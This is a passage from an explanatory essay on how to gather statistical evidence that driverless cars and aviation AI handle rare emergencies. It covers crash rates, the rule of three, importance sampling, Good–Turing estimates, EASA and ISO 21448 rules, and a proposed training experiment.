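None of this means that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. At the March hearing, a Waymo representative said the company's cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers, The Voice of San Francisco reported. This year CarScoops reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes, but that is also Waymo's own figure and may cover different places or a different period.

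Critics object partly to the source of the data. In passing its new law, the California legislature questioned whether companies with a financial interest in expansion disclose enough safety data. The choice of comparison also matters, because human drivers face different risks on other roads or at other times of day. But even if the estimate of human crashes were twice as high as it should be, an 88% reduction would still be a 76% reduction.

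Another criticism is that a count of serious crashes leaves out much of the harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, drove into floods or got in the way of emergency crews. Austin city leaders said the cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The crash figures and the incident reports can both be accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows.

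| Serious crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary driving | 98 | 10 |
| At emergency scenes | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 14 |

The driverless fleet has 86% fewer serious crashes overall, but it is twice as dangerous as human drivers at emergency scenes. Ordinary driving dominates the overall crash figure, just as routine examples dominate an average training loss.

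The table also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. If a patient dies because a stationary robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the death won't appear in the crash statistics.

Driverless cars also tend to fail together. A nervous human driver at a dark traffic light blocks one junction, while drivers at the next junction make their own decisions. Waymo's cars share the same software and assistants, so whatever stops one may stop hundreds. A crash rate collected over millions of ordinary miles mostly measures how the cars perform when help arrives promptly, so it is a poor guide to the few hours when help does not arrive.

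A better comparison would measure how often driverless cars obstruct emergency crews per million miles, and for how long. California's new law will require companies to submit records of obstructions and response times every quarter, and the state will publish summaries for each company. To judge whether the cars do worse than people, somebody would have to collect the same figures for human drivers.

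## How much evidence would show that a system is ready

Counts of blocked ambulances describe systems already on the road. Before approving a system, a developer or regulator has to decide how many emergencies it must handle correctly. That number is usually far larger than a test set contains, although some methods can reduce it.

### Why the average is no help

Emergencies are so rare that they hardly affect an average score. If they make up one case in 100,000, a system that handles every emergency scores only 0.001 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical one that fails in all of them. Chance can hide a difference that small. If a system gets 99% of routine cases right, chance would typically move its average by about 0.001 points even in a test of 100 million cases. But that test would contain about 1,000 emergencies, and scoring them separately would make the difference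 clear.

The kind of test matters too. Zeng and Dong point out that a car with better open-loop accuracy, meaning it matches recorded driving more closely, is not necessarily safer in a closed-loop test, where its actions change what happens next. A test should therefore count an emergency as handled only if the system gets through it, not if its first move merely resembles a human driver's.

### Three hundred emergencies without a failure

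Suppose a system fails in a share *f* of emergencies, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

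Showing that a system fails in less than 1% of emergencies therefore takes about 300 emergencies with no failures. If an emergency occurs every 100,000 miles, that means 30 million miles of driving. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in under two months, but a start-up whose cars drive a million miles a year would need 30 years.

Even if the engineer's system handled all five of her emergencies correctly, it could still fail in 45% of such events. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few trials.) At one emergency per 200,000 flights, she would need 60 million flights to collect 300. Small driving tests, such as the 18 runs that *OpenLongTail* seems to have used, also cannot rule out a high failure rate.

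Requiring a perfect record can also reject a good system. A system that fails in 0.2% of emergencies, a fifth of the 1% target, would still fail at least once in 300 about 45% of the time. A tester can allow for this with a longer test, since one failure in about 475 emergencies, or two in about 630, gives the same bound as none in 300. She has to choose the length beforehand, because extending a test until the result looks good would make a system that misses the target more likely to pass.

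The best-known application of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

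Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. At Waymo's current four million miles a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years. A large fleet can now cover the smaller distance in service, but still not before launch. A company that keeps changing its software also has to argue that miles driven by older versions are evidence about the newest one.

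The calculation for emergencies assumes that the trials are independent and that different kinds of emergency appear in roughly the proportions the system will meet in use. Both assumptions are easy to violate. For example, 300 versions of one flooded street with different parked cars are closer to one emergency than to 300. Even if both assumptions hold, a system can have a perfect record without being tested on an uncommon kind of emergency. If one emergency in 200 involves a fire, 300 emergencies have a 22% chance of including no fire. An average over emergencies can therefore hide failures in rare kinds, much as an average over all driving hides failures in emergencies.

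### Testing dangerous cases more often

A simulator doesn't have to wait for emergencies. With importance sampling, it produces dangerous cases more often than they really occur, and then gives each one less weight to compensate. The estimated failure rate from *n* simulated runs is

(*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *F* is 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 if it didn't. The weight *w* is the probability of that scenario in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

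A hypothetical system crashes in 10% of encounters where the car ahead brakes violently, and never otherwise. If one encounter in 1,000 involves violent braking, the true crash rate is one in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 encounters would produce one crash on average, but could easily produce none or three.

If half of the 10,000 simulated encounters involve violent braking, about 500 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 10,000 again. The typical error of this estimate is about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need more than five million encounters to be as precise.

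This gain of about 500 times is unrealistic, because the tester knew exactly what was dangerous. In a real test she would have to find out. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, published a method for this in 2018 and tried it on motorway driving:

1. They trained a set of models to imitate the drivers in public videos of motorway traffic. Differences between the models represented the range of normal driving.
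2. A simulator drew traffic from this range and ran a complete driving system in it, including the part that interprets camera images.
3. Software picked out the most dangerous runs, judged by how close the car came in time to a collision, and changed the traffic so that similar runs became more likely.
4. After several rounds, it ran the final test and weighted each result as above.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. That is useful, but even a 20-fold increase would not make an event that happens once in 100 million miles easy to study. The method also ranks the dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in normal traffic, so engineers can see what to fix first.

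The gain can vanish in longer and busier scenes. Liu and Feng warn in a 2024 assessment that importance sampling can become severely inefficient there. This happens because a run's weight is the product of the adjustments made at every step. Suppose each step multiplies the weight by 0.9 or 1.1, with equal chance. After 1,000 steps, which take less than two minutes at ten steps a second, a few runs will have enormous weights and nearly all the others will hardly count. A large sample would then be about as informative as an equally weighted sample 21,000 times smaller.

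Liu and Feng's newer method, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains the simulated traffic using only the dangerous moments. They report that this greatly reduces the random variation in what the traffic learns. Changing the traffic only at those moments should also help with the weights, because all the remaining steps then multiply the weight by 1.

Neither method can correct a wrong model of the world. If violent braking happens once in 200 encounters instead of the assumed once in 1,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, but the calculated error is still 4%. This is a serious problem for O'Kelly and colleagues, who acknowledge that their result is meaningful only if the data supports a good estimate of normal traffic. Videos of routine driving give the least information about the rare behaviour that the crash rate depends on.

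Events missing from the simulator are an even bigger problem. Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 is with a flooded road, and the system always drives into the water. This would double its failure rate. But if the simulator contains no floods, there are no flood runs to reweight. More simulation would make the tester more confident in an estimated failure rate that is half the true one.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

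It is possible to estimate how often new kinds of event will appear without knowing what they are. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

If 1,000 incident reports include 60 kinds of incident that appear only once, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 6%. If one report were removed at random, the chance that none of the other 999 described the same kind of incident would be 60 in 1,000. The next report should be about as likely to describe a kind that the earlier reports don't include.

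The estimate is itself uncertain. If another 20 kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual 95% range would be about 4% to 8%.

The Good–Turing estimate would help settle the disagreement about the long tail, because it can be calculated without knowing in advance how many kinds of surprise exist. In Koopman's calculation, a billion miles of driving produced 1,000 dangerous surprises, from either 100 or 100,000 equally common kinds. With 100 kinds, nearly all would have appeared several times, and the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99%.

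An engineer can also recalculate the estimate as her collection grows. If it falls from 6% to 1%, collecting more examples is working. If it stays at 6%, the strategy of finding and fixing every kind is probably failing.

The method assumes that events are independent and that their mix doesn't change. A new type of aircraft, a move to a snowier city or a new reporting rule would change the mix. The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the data, so an estimate based on voluntary incident reports predicts the next report rather than the next emergency.

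The hardest assumption to satisfy is that everyone agrees on what counts as a kind of emergency. New kinds will be rare if "engine failure" is one kind, but almost every report will be new if "engine failure at night, in icing, with a student pilot" is a separate kind. An engineer could therefore make her collection look nearly complete by merging categories. She should set the categories before counting, and put two events in different categories only if they need different responses.

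A new kind of event isn't necessarily dangerous, but the estimate does show how much a test built from a list of known emergencies leaves out. Suppose a system fails in 1% of emergencies of known kinds and in half of the new ones, which make up 6% of the total. Its overall failure rate is

0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 50% ≈ 3.9%

A test with 300 emergencies from the list could give a failure rate of about 1% when the real rate is almost four times that. Eliminating every failure on the listed emergencies would lower the overall rate only to 3%.

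### What aviation and automotive rules ask for

EASA's rules for AI are unfinished. The agency published its first proposal, which it says responds to the European Union's AI Act, on 10 November 2025 and took comments until 10 March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had still not published its responses to the comments. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a later one will adapt those standards to particular areas of aviation.

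In its March 2024 guidance, EASA expects a developer to define the operating domain as a set of measurable parameters, including any limits on one parameter that depend on the value of another. The developer should show that the data is complete and representative, trace where it came from, and keep the test data suitably independent of the training data. The finished system should monitor whether it is still inside its domain and detect out-of-distribution inputs. The developer may fill gaps in the recorded data with altered or synthetic examples.

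EASA leaves much of data cleaning to the developer's judgement. It suggests keeping outliers, capping them or sometimes removing them, depending on the effect on the data requirements. For missing values, it suggests deleting the record or filling the gap, usually with the average. Either choice could hide an aircraft whose transponder failed in an emergency. Capping could be even worse than deletion, because it could turn a genuine dive into a false example of a gentler descent, like the capped rainfall totals that caused errors in GraphCast.

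The guidance gives some protection against this, because developers have to check that the data still meets their requirements after every change, and to pay attention to edge cases and novelties. But if a developer never wrote down that the data must include engine failures, a filter could remove all of them without breaking any requirement.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence for a system covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". That is the right question, but EASA doesn't say how many abnormal cases would be enough. It says the effort should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, and that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not sufficient. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes research on ways to check whether data is complete and to handle corner cases.

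The 2024 guidance would not cover a system that learned to fly through emergencies by trial and error in a simulator, which is a form of reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

For cars, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, first published as a full edition in 2022. It covers hazards that arise without a broken component, such as the "functional insufficiency" that NHTSA found in driverless cars at emergency scenes. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

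ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard prescribes no universal number of miles or emergencies, and developers set their own targets.

The rule of three and importance sampling can show how a system handles hazards that somebody has already described, while the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how many remain undescribed. A regulator could reasonably ask for all three results and the assumptions behind each, since a company's statement that it has tested "a wide range of edge cases" provides none of them.

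### An experiment on cleaning, breadth and simulation

Researchers can use these methods to measure whether a system is ready, but not to explain why it isn't. To find out how much cleaning, breadth and simulation each contribute, they would have to vary each one separately and test the resulting systems on the same emergencies.

The engineer's five emergencies are too few for this, so she would need to pool flight records from many airlines. The researchers would correct or remove confirmed errors in all versions of the training data. They would then make three choices, each with a control that keeps the amount of data or practice the same.

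| What varies | Treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Remove the strangest 0.1% of valid records | Remove 0.1% of valid records at random |
| Breadth | Add data from outside aviation | Add the same amount of routine flight data |
| Simulation | Practise emergencies in a simulator | Practise routine flights in it for the same number of hours |

The experiment would run as follows:

1. People outside the team choose 12 kinds of emergency and divide them into three groups of four.
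2. They withhold one group from everything the models learn from, including the outside data and the training simulator. The other eight kinds stay in the original flight records at their natural rarity.
3. The researchers train models with every combination of the three choices, which makes eight combinations. They train five models for each, all with the same design, size and number of training steps.
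4. They repeat this twice, withholding a different group each time, for a total of 120 models.
5. Each model faces 300 emergencies of the withheld kinds and 300 new examples of the other kinds, in a closed-loop test. A different team builds the test simulator and checks it against recordings of real emergencies.
6. The researchers record separately whether the model detected the problem, judged it correctly and responded well. They also count how often it took drastic action on routine flights.

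A separate test simulator is necessary because a model may have learned the quirks of the one it practised in. False alarms need to be counted too, because otherwise a model that treats every flight as an emergency would get an excellent detection score.

Testing all eight combinations takes more work than changing one thing at a time, but the effects may depend on one another. Suppose the failure rates on the eight rare but known kinds came out like this, in invented numbers:

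| | No emergency practice | Emergency practice |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 30% | 15% |
| Strangest records removed | 50% | 16% |

Cleaning adds 20 points to the failure rate without practice but only 1 point with it, so the average of 10.5 points describes neither column. This result would support the Simulate view that practice can replace lost examples. If cleaning added 20 points in both columns, the real examples would have taught the models something that the simulator couldn't.

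The withheld kinds of emergency are a harder test. If outside data improved responses to them more than additional routine flights did, that would be strong evidence for Broaden. If it improved only detection, a general model might be more useful for raising the alarm than for flying the aircraft. Supporters of Collect would expect little improvement of any kind without real examples. If every combination failed often on the withheld kinds, a system would need a reliable fallback whatever its training, as Bound requires.

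For each of the three choices, the experiment compares 60 models with 60 others. The number of models matters because testing one model on thousands more emergencies would not show how much results vary between training runs.

The FourCastNet experiment used 25 models, each of which took about a week to train on four graphics chips. At that rate, training 120 models would take about 12 weeks on ten four-chip machines. Retraining the largest general models 120 times would be too expensive, so the test would have to use smaller ones. This puts Broaden at a disadvantage, because outside data may help a large model more than a small one. The researchers could partly correct for this by repeating only the breadth comparison with a few much larger models, using the same withheld emergencies.
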